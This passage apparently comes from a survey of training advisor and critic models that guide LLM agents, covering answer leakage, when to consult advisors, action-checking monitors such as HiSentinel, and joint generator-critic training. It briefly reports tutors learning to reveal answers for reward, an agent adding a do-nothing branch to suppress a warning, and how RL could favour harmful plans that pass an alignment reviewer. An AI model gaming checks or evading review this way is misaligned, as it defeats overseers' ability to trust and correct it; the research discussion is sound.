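Training makes the correct solution more likely and the wrong one less likely, but it doesn't encourage the hints. The advisor gradually gets better at solving problems and writes complete solutions more often. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this in their experiments with step-by-step mathematics, where the advisor increasingly supplied solutions after a few hundred training steps.

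The same could have happened on the tax task in Advisor Models. The advisor saw the financial details, the instructions and the first attempt, so it could have learned to calculate the tax and state the result. The paper does not report how often the advice contained the final figure, or how well the trained advisor did the task on its own. The gain for GPT-5.2 is real in either case, but it may come from the advisor having become a specialised tax model, which a developer could perhaps use without GPT-5.2.

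Experiments with tutors show how strong the incentive is. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a seven-billion-parameter tutor to help a frozen model with mathematics problems. Their reward was:

reward = share of the student's final answers that are right − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the tutoring, otherwise 0)

The judges rejected conversations that gave away the answer or were otherwise unhelpful. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training, and the student's success rate rose by 36.2 points. With λ = 0.75, the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations and the student gained 25.3 points. That is more than twice the 11.3 points gained with the untrained tutor, so the tutor had learned to do more than reveal answers.

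Testing the student on a different problem removes the benefit of revealing the first answer, but it doesn't necessarily stop the tutor from revealing it. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested their student on a similar problem with new numbers or a new story, and hid everything the tutor had written. The tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

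Other projects also guard against leaking the answer. *RLAD* (2025) combines an instruction not to reveal the answer with a model that checks for leaks. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions for a solver, and lowers the reward if the rewritten question makes the correct answer much easier for another model to predict. This penalty can catch leaks that don't state the answer explicitly.

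In mathematics, a trained advisor can help a solver while rarely giving it an answer to copy. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write up to ten short hints for a frozen 32-billion-parameter solver. They tested it on 1,000 problems that the solver had failed 128 times. In 128 fresh attempts without hints, the solver found at least one correct answer for 19.0% of these problems. With the trained model's hints, this rose to 39.2%. A checker found the correct answer in 0.44% of the hints.

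The small model probably couldn't solve such hard problems, so it had few correct solutions to give the larger model. Training it to answer directly gave worse results than using it to write hints for the larger model. Hints written for other problems raised the figure only to 23.9%, so the hints had to fit the problem. Hints also helped Llama-3.3-70B, raising its rate from 26.2% to 34.3%. They are mainly useful to people who can check many attempts, since a single attempt with a hint succeeded only 2.18% of the time.

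Copying is therefore most concerning when the advisor can solve the task without further information. Copying is harder when the task requires tools, but it's still possible because the agent may already have gathered enough evidence for the advisor to solve it.

### The cost of repeated runs

Training the small advisor itself takes little compute, but the agent has to run many times to produce the rewards. Caddie needs 16 continuations for each sampled situation, or 80 if it averages five per critique. The MuSiQue advisors trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which comes to about 256,000 continuations even if the batch size counts single critiques, plus those for the discarded groups. This was practical with a four-billion-parameter agent, short contexts and eight GPUs, but it would take far more compute with a coding agent that works for an hour per task.

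Labiad and colleagues ran the solver 1,024 times on each problem in a training batch, with 128 attempts for each of eight sets of hints. Running the solver and judging its answers took about 94% of the training time. Training happens only once, and writing the hints afterwards adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed for 128 attempts.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* avoids most of the repetition by working out good advice after the agent has finished. A strong model uses the agent's failures to write a short list of strategies, and the agent tries every strategy on each training task. A teacher model then looks at the results and the correct answer and writes the advice that would have helped. A small advisor learns by supervised fine-tuning to write this advice from the task alone. With five strategies plus the agent's normal approach, 200 tasks would need 1,200 runs, compared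 with 32,000 in Asawa and colleagues' example.

The method raised a commercial research agent's score on a finance benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%, and a small agent's success rate on a simulated shopping website from 3.8% to 23.2%. Each strategy gets only one run per task, so a lucky result can mislead the teacher. The advisor also learns only from strategies that someone thought to try, whereas reinforcement learning can discover others. If each run takes minutes or costs dollars, a developer may have to accept that limit.

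## Deciding when to consult the advisor

Advice is most useful when the agent has learned enough for the advisor to say something specific but hasn't yet committed to an approach. Each consultation also costs money, because the advisor has to read the trajectory again. Developers have tried several triggers:

| Trigger | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every few steps | Covers the whole task | Pays for many reviews of work that is going well |
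| At random | Needs no knowledge of the task | Ignores what the agent is doing |
| A warning sign, such as a repeated command | A simple program can detect it | Misses an agent that works tidily towards the wrong fix |
| A fixed event, such as the first code edit | Comes at a known decision | Gives no help with later problems |
| Before each action runs | Can stop a harmful action | A model has to read every action |
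| When the agent asks | Skips tasks that need no help | An agent that hasn't noticed its mistake won't ask |

### The same advisor at different steps

An appendix to *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* compares two of these triggers for Caddie, the small advisor trained on the agent's success or failure. Either a program consulted the advisor at a fixed step, or the agent could ask once, whenever it chose. The four reported comparisons were selected because the fixed step did better, by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, so they show only that letting the agent decide when to ask can work less well.

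The timing of advice made the largest difference for Qwen3.8-27B with Wikipedia, which scored 25.94% when it received advice at step 4 and 19.06% when it asked for advice itself. It scored 26.69% without an advisor in the main experiments, so the better timing may only have avoided harming its score.

The choice of step also made a large difference. These are the success rates on MuSiQue with supplied passages, using the same advisor throughout:

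| Agent | No advice | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.56% | 22.12% | 17.75% | 30.88% | 33.69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 36.44% | 35.44% | 41.50% | 36.38% |

For Qwen3-4B, waiting one more step before consulting the advisor raised the success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%. The best step differed for the larger agent, so a developer would have to search for it again with each new agent. In the airline customer-service tasks, timing mattered because advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, while advice at step 3 could come after the agent had committed to it. Polezhaev and colleagues could not use the trajectories to explain other differences.

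The paper also defines a random trigger, which consults the advisor with the same probability at every step, but the appendix has no results for it.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic's advisor tool, launched in April 2026, lets a cheaper Claude model do the task and decide when to consult a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the developers' documentation, a consultation works like this:

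1. The agent calls the advisor as it would call any other tool. The call contains no question and only sets the moment.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, the agent's actions and their results.
3. The advisor, which has no tools of its own, writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes on only the advice.
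4. The agent reads the advice and continues.

The stronger model's higher price applies only to reading the conversation and writing this short advice. The cheaper model writes everything else.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The benchmark has 300 problems in nine programming languages, and the scores are averages over five trials. But according to the footnotes, Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and received a recommended set of coding instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the score, and turning off thinking could account for some or all of the saving.

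The result for Haiku 4.5 is easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, its score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus advisor. All the BrowseComp runs had thinking off, and Haiku did not receive the coding instructions. The test had 1,266 problems with one attempt at each, so chance can't explain the gain. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Sonnet also scored higher and cost less with the advisor. All of those runs had thinking off too, and neither Sonnet nor Haiku received the coding instructions when using the advisor.

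The current documentation requires an advisor at least as capable as the agent. For example, a Sonnet 5 agent can use Opus 5.5 as its advisor. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a Fable 5.2 agent needs Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, so its advisor may be a second copy of the same model. Anthropic says the benefit shrinks as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's. It recommends the tool for long tasks in which most steps are routine but the plan matters, and considers it a poor fit for single questions or work that needs the stronger model at every step.

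The recommended instructions for coding tasks tell the agent to look around first, then consult the advisor before it writes anything. They also tell it to ask when it is stuck, when it is considering a different approach, and when it thinks it has finished. This usually leads to two or three consultations per task. Without such instructions, agents tend to ask too rarely.

Anthropic's internal tests show how much the right amount of prompting depends on the model and the task:

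| Added instruction | Where | Approximate effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder if the agent hasn't asked by its second turn | Haiku 4.5 | +7 points |
| The same reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| The same reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Detailed instructions, with a rule to ask before the first edit | Haiku 4.5, coding | +7.5 points |
| The same instructions | A web-browsing test | −4 points |
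| A rule to ask before the first edit | Opus, tasks where it asked too rarely | +7 to +10 points |
| The same rule | Opus, mixed tasks | About zero |

An early reminder can also replace a better consultation later. Where agents normally first asked for advice at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor had little to read at turn 2, and the agent had used its request before it reached the difficult decision.

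A developer can limit the number of consultations per turn and the length of each one. On 40 hard reasoning problems, capping the advisor at 2,048 tokens cut its average output to about a seventh. The test found no detectable loss of quality, but it was small enough to miss a moderate one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can ask for a consultation in their instructions, but they can't force one or set a cap.

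When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer receives only encrypted advice, which the server decrypts for the agent. The developer therefore can't directly check whether the advice was wrong or whether the agent copied a solution from it. A developer who wants to examine the advice can use Opus 4.8, which returns readable text.

### Learning when to ask

The nearest outside test of Anthropic's recommended timing is in *Ask Your Advisor*, though it used Google's models instead of Anthropic's tool. Gemini 3 Flash did the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it. The agent could receive advice before each new instruction, when progress stalled, and just before it submitted its work, up to four times per task. The researchers compared several ways of choosing among these moments on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 customer-service tasks, with three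 runs of each:

| When the agent receives advice | SWE-bench | Cost on SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | $11.48 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Once, at the start | 24.0% | $10.90 | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| At random | 28.0% | $17.33 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| When the agent system asks | 29.3% | $15.77 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At every opportunity, up to four | 34.0% | $21.39 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
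| By rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3% | $21.50 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| By a learned policy (ARIA) | 48.0% | $22.09 | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor's model does the whole task | 62.0% | $45.90 | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On SWE-bench, random timing, Anthropic's rules and ARIA all produced 2.5 to 2.8 consultations per task, so the difference between random timing (28.0%) and ARIA (48.0%) comes mostly from timing. ARIA's lead over Anthropic's rules is smaller, about three tasks out of 50, and the two tied on Terminal-Bench.

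ARIA is a lookup table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the stage of the task (four), the latest output (an error, no error or no output yet) and whether the agent has already had advice. It learns from practice tasks whether consulting pays off in each situation, using this score:

score = 1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0 − price × number of consultations

The penalty for each consultation is a fraction of the value of solving one task. With a penalty of 0.025, for example, a consultation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. When the penalty was five times as large, ARIA consulted the advisor 1.55 times per task instead of 2.78, and its success rate on SWE-bench fell to 29.3%.

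The best moments to consult the advisor differed by task. On SWE-bench, 53.5% of ARIA's consultations came just before submission. In customer service, 82.2% came after the first few decisions but before the end. This helps explain why asking for advice at every opportunity did worse on SWE-bench, since an agent limited to four consultations can use them all before the end of a long task. Raising the limit to ten increased success on SWE-bench from 34.0% to 54.7%, higher than ARIA's rate, at a cost of $27.81, but lowered success in customer service. A developer who can afford more advice for a coding agent may therefore not need a learned policy.

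When the agent decided for itself when to consult the advisor, it asked only 0.41 to 0.61 times per task, mostly in the final third. On SWE-bench, it succeeded about as often as with random timing, with less than a fifth as many consultations. Its judgement about when to ask seems to have been reasonable, but it asked too seldom, as Anthropic also found with coding agents.

Even when the advice was well timed, the agent didn't always use it. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, the main problem was that the agent ignored relevant input. This was most common just before submission, when the agent already had a solution. A language model classified the failures, and people checked a sample.

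### One plan before the first edit

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) consults the advisor once, when a coding agent first tries to edit the source code. A program can easily detect this moment, and by then the agent has investigated the problem but hasn't yet changed anything. The program blocks the edit and sends the advisor the task and the investigation so far, without the proposed edit. The advisor writes a plan that names the likely cause, the code to change and the intended repair. The agent then continues with the plan in its context.

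In 476 recorded runs in which Qwen3-Coder-30B edited the source code, the median first edit came 60% of the way through the agent's actions. A single consultation at the start of the task, long before that point, had little effect in *Ask Your Advisor*.

The researchers compared this trigger with two others, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the advisor each time. LivePlan consults the advisor when fixed rules detect repetition, stalled progress or a skipped stage. The overseer from the coding agent SICA reviews the trajectory at intervals and decides whether to intervene.

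| Trigger | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks) | Advisor's cost per Verified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 50.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Warning signs (LivePlan) | 61.8% | 39.3% | 5 cents |
| Regular review (SICA) | 67.6% | 44.3% | 46 cents |
| First edit (PAUSE) | 65.0% | 43.0% | 5 cents |

The differences between PAUSE and the other two triggers are not statistically significant on either benchmark, but regular review made about 20 calls per task and nearly doubled the number of tokens the agent used. A developer would therefore need a strong reason to use regular review, although it's possible, given the data, that it solves a few percent more tasks.

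The evidence for consulting the advisor immediately before the first edit is weaker. Patel and colleagues restored failed runs to different points and gave each a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 161 tasks, the agent solved 56 when it resumed from its last recorded reasoning step before the first edit, 43 when it resumed after 20% of its actions, 50 when it resumed immediately before the edit, and 50 when it resumed after 90% of its actions. None of the paired differences was significant. The live version most closely matches the third condition because it also interrupts the agent immediately before the edit.

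The choice of advisor mattered much more. Among 223 failed runs, the agent recovered 9 when it simply continued, 12 with a plan from its own model, and 79 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model working out the repair. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol doing the tasks alone, and the public fixes for these issues may have been in its training data.

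The trigger also depends on the agent using a file editor. In Pi, another program for running agents, the gain was 6.0 points, compared with 14.8 in the main experiment. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes changed code there through shell commands, which didn't trigger a consultation, but they didn't count how often. A developer who adopts this trigger should make sure it covers every way the agent can modify files.

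### Checking each action before it runs

Regular reviews and warning signs can come too late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line attempts. Half had made their decisive mistake by step 7, recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible failure came around step 16. Their method, HiSentinel, therefore uses a small model to check each action after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The model makes one of three decisions:

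- Allow: the action runs unchanged.
- Redirect: the program withholds the action, and the agent reads a short criticism and proposes another.
- Pause: the agent waits while a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference.

The critic should allow an imperfect action unless intervening is likely to help the agent finish the task, since agents correct many small mistakes themselves.

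The difficulty is that the best evidence about an action comes after it runs. Zhao and colleagues used this evidence in training. GPT-5.5 labelled actions from three sets of coding trajectories according to written guidelines, and people then checked the proposed interventions and rejected 25.3% of them. The researchers took examples of when to pause from real cases in which a coding agent had asked its user a question. This left 5,680 actions for training and 1,243 for testing.

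A 30-billion-parameter teacher model learned to judge these actions after reading what happened next. A student model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from the labels and the teacher's probabilities, but read only what had happened before the action. It learned from the teacher's probabilities only when the teacher was right and reading the outcome had raised its confidence in the right answer. For example, if the right decision was to intervene, the student learned from the teacher's probability if the outcome raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, but not if the outcome lowered it from 0.8 to 0.7. Zhao and colleagues trained the writing of criticisms separately, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference training.

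Tests of the method used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 coding tasks with important details removed. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Supervision | Qwen3-Coder, 50 tasks | Devstral, 50 tasks | Qwen3-Coder, missing details | Devstral, missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| *Steer, Don't Solve* critic (4B), every five steps | 28% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
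| Prompted 1.7B model, every five steps | 20% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Prompted 1.7B model, before each action | 32% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| HiSentinel (1.7B), before each action | 44% | 30% | 33% | 27% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second. With Qwen3-Coder, average tokens per task on the first set rose from 0.29 million to 0.43 million.

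HiSentinel did better than both periodic critics, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because one periodic critic had no special training and the other had trained with different agents. Checking every action with an untrained model helped little or not at all, so the training probably mattered more than the timing. When Zhao and colleagues trained the small model without the teacher, Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the first set fell from 44% to 34%. With a teacher that couldn't read the outcome, it was 36%.

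The gain from 30% to 44% is a net seven tasks, with eight newly solved and one lost. It is also somewhat fragile. In another run, the researchers stored and reused some of the small model's calculations to save time. This should not have changed its decisions, but tiny numerical differences altered a few, and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. All three agents improved, but a larger test could find a much smaller effect.

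Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions on the 50 tasks beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Only three of the 284 interventions by the prompted model that commented every five steps were beneficial. One of HiSentinel's helpful interventions came in a task from Sphinx, where the agent tried to suppress a warning by adding a branch that did nothing. The program would still have reached the warning, so HiSentinel blocked the edit. The agent then moved the check to the right place and passed the tests.

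### Reviewing an agent's plans for alignment

Seth Herd's 2023 post *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* also proposes a check between choosing an action and executing it, to make agents safer. One instance of a language model would plan, and another instance or a different model would check the plan and the agent's internal reasoning against the goals people had set. If the reviewer predicted too much harm, the agent would drop the plan or ask a person.

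Herd contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises a response against written principles and revises it, and the revised responses become training data. The review Herd proposes can veto or change a plan before the agent carries it out. A later post, *System 2 alignment*, argues that developers will want such reviews anyway to make agents more capable and avoid serious mistakes, so using them for alignment would take almost no extra development work.

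One objection is that further reinforcement learning on the agent's results would favour plans that pass review, including harmful plans that sound harmless, because a blocked plan can't succeed. The proposal uses the review to decide whether to block a plan, not as a training signal, but this separation is secure only if the agent's weights stay frozen while the reviewer is in use. Developers have a strong incentive to keep training the agent, because training makes agents more capable.

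The reviewer may also share the planner's weaknesses, especially if both are the same model. Even if it doesn't, it has to predict consequences from a written plan, which may omit the harmful part.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full proposal. HiSentinel shows that a separate model can usefully block actions before they run, but it was trained on labels for whether the agent will finish the task, and a misaligned agent might still finish it. Zhao and colleagues also tested HiSentinel on programming cases from R-Judge, a benchmark that asks whether an agent's recorded behaviour was safe. The 1.7-billion-parameter version achieved a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had not been trained to judge safety, so a dedicated reviewer might do better. But a reviewer with that accuracy would be far too unreliable to be an agent's main safeguard.

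## Training the generator and its critic together

Xi and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed when they trained a critic with Critique-RL, so the critic trained on the same kinds of mistakes throughout. If the generator also learns from the critiques, its mistakes change. For example, a coding agent might learn to stop repeating failed commands and then fail mostly because it misreads the bug. A critic that has only learned to spot repeated commands then becomes what researchers call stale, because it has little useful feedback left to give.

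This happened to Caddie's advisor, which gave its agent little help on questions with supplied passages once the agent had been trained. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* leaves joint training of the agent and advisor to future work, but several other projects have tried it.

### The alternating loop

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Jinyoung Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B as a generator and another as its critic. The tasks were creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. Each round of training works like this:

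1. The generator answers 2,000 prompts. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the generator writes a separate revision for each critique.
2. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, judges how useful each critique was. GRPO makes the critic more likely to write the critiques with higher scores. The generator's weights don't change in this step.
3. The updated critic and the generator produce one revision for each of 3,000 prompts. The judge compares each revision with the first answer, without seeing the critique, and the researchers keep 2,000 pairs in which it preferred the revision.
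4. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator to favour the revision over the first answer, given only the original prompt.
5. The next round starts with the new generator and the new critic.

If the generator had written `sorted(xs)[-2]` and then corrected it to `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, step 4 would train it to write the second version on its first attempt, with no critique in the prompt.

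### Better-rated critiques and more useful ones

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues tested what makes a critique useful, using 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a set of writing tasks whose answers a model scores. In five comparisons, they kept the first answer and the generator the same and replaced an eight-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. In four others, they kept the first answer and the critique the same and had a larger generator write the revision. The table shows the change in score, in points on a ten-point scale.

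| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger generator | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The judge rated the larger critics' feedback higher, but the generators didn't reliably follow it more closely, and two followed it less closely. Answers still improved more with the larger critic in all five comparisons, though the difference was small given the increase in size.

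One prompt asked for a revised martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and plot. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator did most of this. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 compared with 8.33, but the generator adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for the simpler critique. The researchers picked this case because it shows the pattern, so it illustrates how a generator can fail to follow a higher-rated critique but not how often this happens.

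The larger generators' advantage is harder to interpret, because a larger model would probably improve a smaller model's story even without a critique. This comparison didn't include a condition without critiques.

### Rewarding critiques that the generator can use

A critic could learn from these results to ask for changes that its own generator can make. Kim and colleagues' reward for this is TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and rates four things:

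- whether the critique names a real and important weakness
- whether the generator followed it
- whether the criticised aspect improved
- whether the critique and the revision stayed true to the original request

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The four ratings are reasoning that the judge writes out before giving this score, and no formula combines them.

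The researchers compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards, one for the quality of the critique alone and one for a better revision. They also tested gpt-oss-120B as a critic, without extra training. The original generator scored 72.33 on WritingBench. The middle column shows the scores of the generator's revised answers with each critic, and the last column shows the scores of its first answers after training on revisions made with that critic.

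| Critic | Revision by the original generator | First answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for a better revision | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| 8B, TAIScore, three alternating rounds | – | 76.72 |

The small critic outperformed gpt-oss-120B, which is about 15 times its size. But gpt-oss-120B also supplied the scores that the small critic learned from, so it contributed to both results. The larger model was evidently better at identifying useful critiques than at writing them.

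The content of the critiques mattered. When the researchers gave the generator a TAIScore critique written for a different answer, the revision scored 72.88, lower than a revision made without a critique.

Most of the rise from 72.33 to 76.72 came without training the critic. Training the generator on revisions made with the untrained 120B critic added 3.08 points. Using the TAIScore critic added 0.55 points, and alternating the training added another 0.76. Training on revisions made without any critique might also have produced some of the 3.08-point gain, but the researchers didn't test this.

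Alternating also changed the generator's training data, not just the critic. In each round, the generator trained on fresh revisions of its own latest answers, whereas in the other conditions it trained once, on revisions from the original generator. An experiment that refreshed the revisions but kept the critic fixed would separate the effect of the new data from that of the updated critic. Results on other benchmarks varied. On HelloBench, a test of long answers, alternating raised the score from 36.48 to 39.84 on one part but only from 53.78 to 54.62 on another.

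A test of three critics gives better evidence for fitting a critic to its generator. The researchers trained the critics in the same way but with different generators, then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic trained with Qwen3-8B, 75.08 with the one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The two mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic. If a generator changes as much during training as these models differ from each other, a critic trained with an earlier version of it could lose much of its advantage.

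Models did nearly all the judging in these experiments. One model both scored the critiques and chose the generator's training examples, and other models scored the final answers. If these models all give higher scores to the same superficial features, training could raise the scores without improving the writing. As a check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions. Excluding ties, the two judges picked the same candidate from a pair 77.9% of the time, but two models can agree because they share a bias.

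The human comparison is more convincing. Three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator from the alternating loop on 36 prompts and the one trained with the fixed TAIScore critic on five, and called eight a tie. They also preferred the TAIScore generator to the one trained with the 120B critic, by 35 prompts to seven.

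### ECHO and the evidence that critics go stale

ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, updates an agent and its critic at the same time. The agent attempts a task and gets a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score, then writes eight critiques. The agent tries the task again with each critique in its context. Training favours the best retries and the critiques that led to them.

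Zhicong Li, Jiang and colleagues wanted the critic to keep finding small faults once the agent was already doing well. The critic's reward is therefore:

reward = ln((1 − first score + 0.1) ÷ (1 − retry score + 0.1))

A rise in score from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a reward of 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gets 0.29. This difference matters less under GRPO, because all eight critiques share the same first score, which cancels out. The formula still widens the reward gap between a perfect retry and a nearly perfect one, but it changes nothing on tasks scored only as pass or fail. Replacing it with the plain improvement in score lowered Qwen3-4B's result from 90.0 to 86.7 on a shopping website and from 82.9 to 78.6 on simulated science experiments.

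The researchers tested two small models, each with a critic that started as a copy of it. They compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a version of ECHO in which the critic never changed:

| Model and training | Shopping | Household tasks | Science | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
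| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

On average, training with a fixed critic was slightly worse than training without one, mainly because of the science tasks. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO, a fairly small increase for gains of five to seven points.

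Li and colleagues attribute the fixed critic's poor results to staleness. To show that the agent's mistakes changed, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe failures from early, middle and late in training. The descriptions formed different clusters at each stage, although they overlapped on the household and science tasks. On the shopping website, the fixed critic looked strong early in training but fell behind later.

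But the fixed critic had never been trained. It may have done worse because it was a poor critic from the start, and ECHO may have pulled ahead over time simply because its critic was learning. To isolate the effect of staleness, the researchers would have had to train a critic for a while and then freeze it.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) comes closer to measuring staleness, although its verifier gives verdicts rather than critiques. When the verifier stayed fixed, its error rate rose as the generator improved. When both models trained together, the error rate fell and the generator did better on all five benchmarks. In *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), which refines a model's instructions, freezing the critic lowered the score by 4.4 points, but this result also compares a trained critic with an untrained one.

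ECHO's critic adapted during training. On the shopping website, the share of its critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Its critiques also stayed useful. Early in training, a retry with a critique gained 5.7 points more than a retry without one, and late in training the difference was 7.3 points.

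### One model in both roles

ECHO trains the agent only on retries that follow a critique, so the agent could come to rely on having one. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to do the task and to criticise its own failures, aiming to prevent this reliance and remove the need for a separate critic.

When the model fails a task, it is prompted to write a critique that diagnoses the failure and gives a few tips. It then starts the task again with the tips in its context. In one example, the model kept trying to cool an apple at the sink. It wrote in its critique that it should use the fridge, and the next attempt succeeded. The reward for a critique is 1 if the next attempt succeeds, and otherwise equals any improvement in the score.

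Training then removes the tips from the prompt and treats the second attempt as if the model had made it alone. Many of the words in that attempt might have been unlikely without the tips, so each one gets a weight:

weight = probability without the tips ÷ probability with the tips

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.6 with the tips and 0.3 without them, the word's weight is 0.5. If the probability without the tips is only 0.006, the weight is 0.01. The maximum weight is 2. The weighting stops the model from imitating behaviour that makes sense only when it has the tips, but it also gives the least weight to the words that the tips influenced most. Removing the weights lowered the average score from 69.8 to 67.8.

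The table compares ICRL with GRPO and Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that trains on revisions but, according to Lin and colleagues, leaves the critic unchanged. All scores are for models working without critiques.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

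Training with critiques clearly improved the model's unaided performance. Critique-GRPO already achieved most of that gain, and ICRL's lead of one to two points is small enough that it could change from one training run to another.

Critiques still helped after training. The 8B model completed 90.5% of the household tasks alone and 95.0% when it could criticise a failed attempt and try again. With critiques from Qwen3-32B, which were about nine times as long, it completed 94.5%. On the shopping website, the rates were 76.0% alone, 78.5% with its own critiques and 80.0% with those from Qwen3-32B. The model got a second attempt only after a failure, so critiques could not lower its rate, and some of the rise comes from the extra attempt. ICRL therefore made a separate critic largely unnecessary on these tasks, but the model had not learned everything it could from its critiques.

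Other projects have found that critiques in training improve a generator's first attempts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a generator to revise its answers with feedback from a frozen verifier. The generator's first attempts, made without feedback, then succeeded about 30% more often in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. A fixed critic can therefore remain useful during training, at least if it is good at the start. *CAST* (2026) fine-tunes an agent on successful attempts that include a critic's feedback, and the agent can then work with or without the critic.

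Learning to critique work on a task may make a model better at doing the task. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan et al. (2026) added practice in criticising code to a model's reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat models trained only to write code on every benchmark they tried, and it also improved at logic puzzles.

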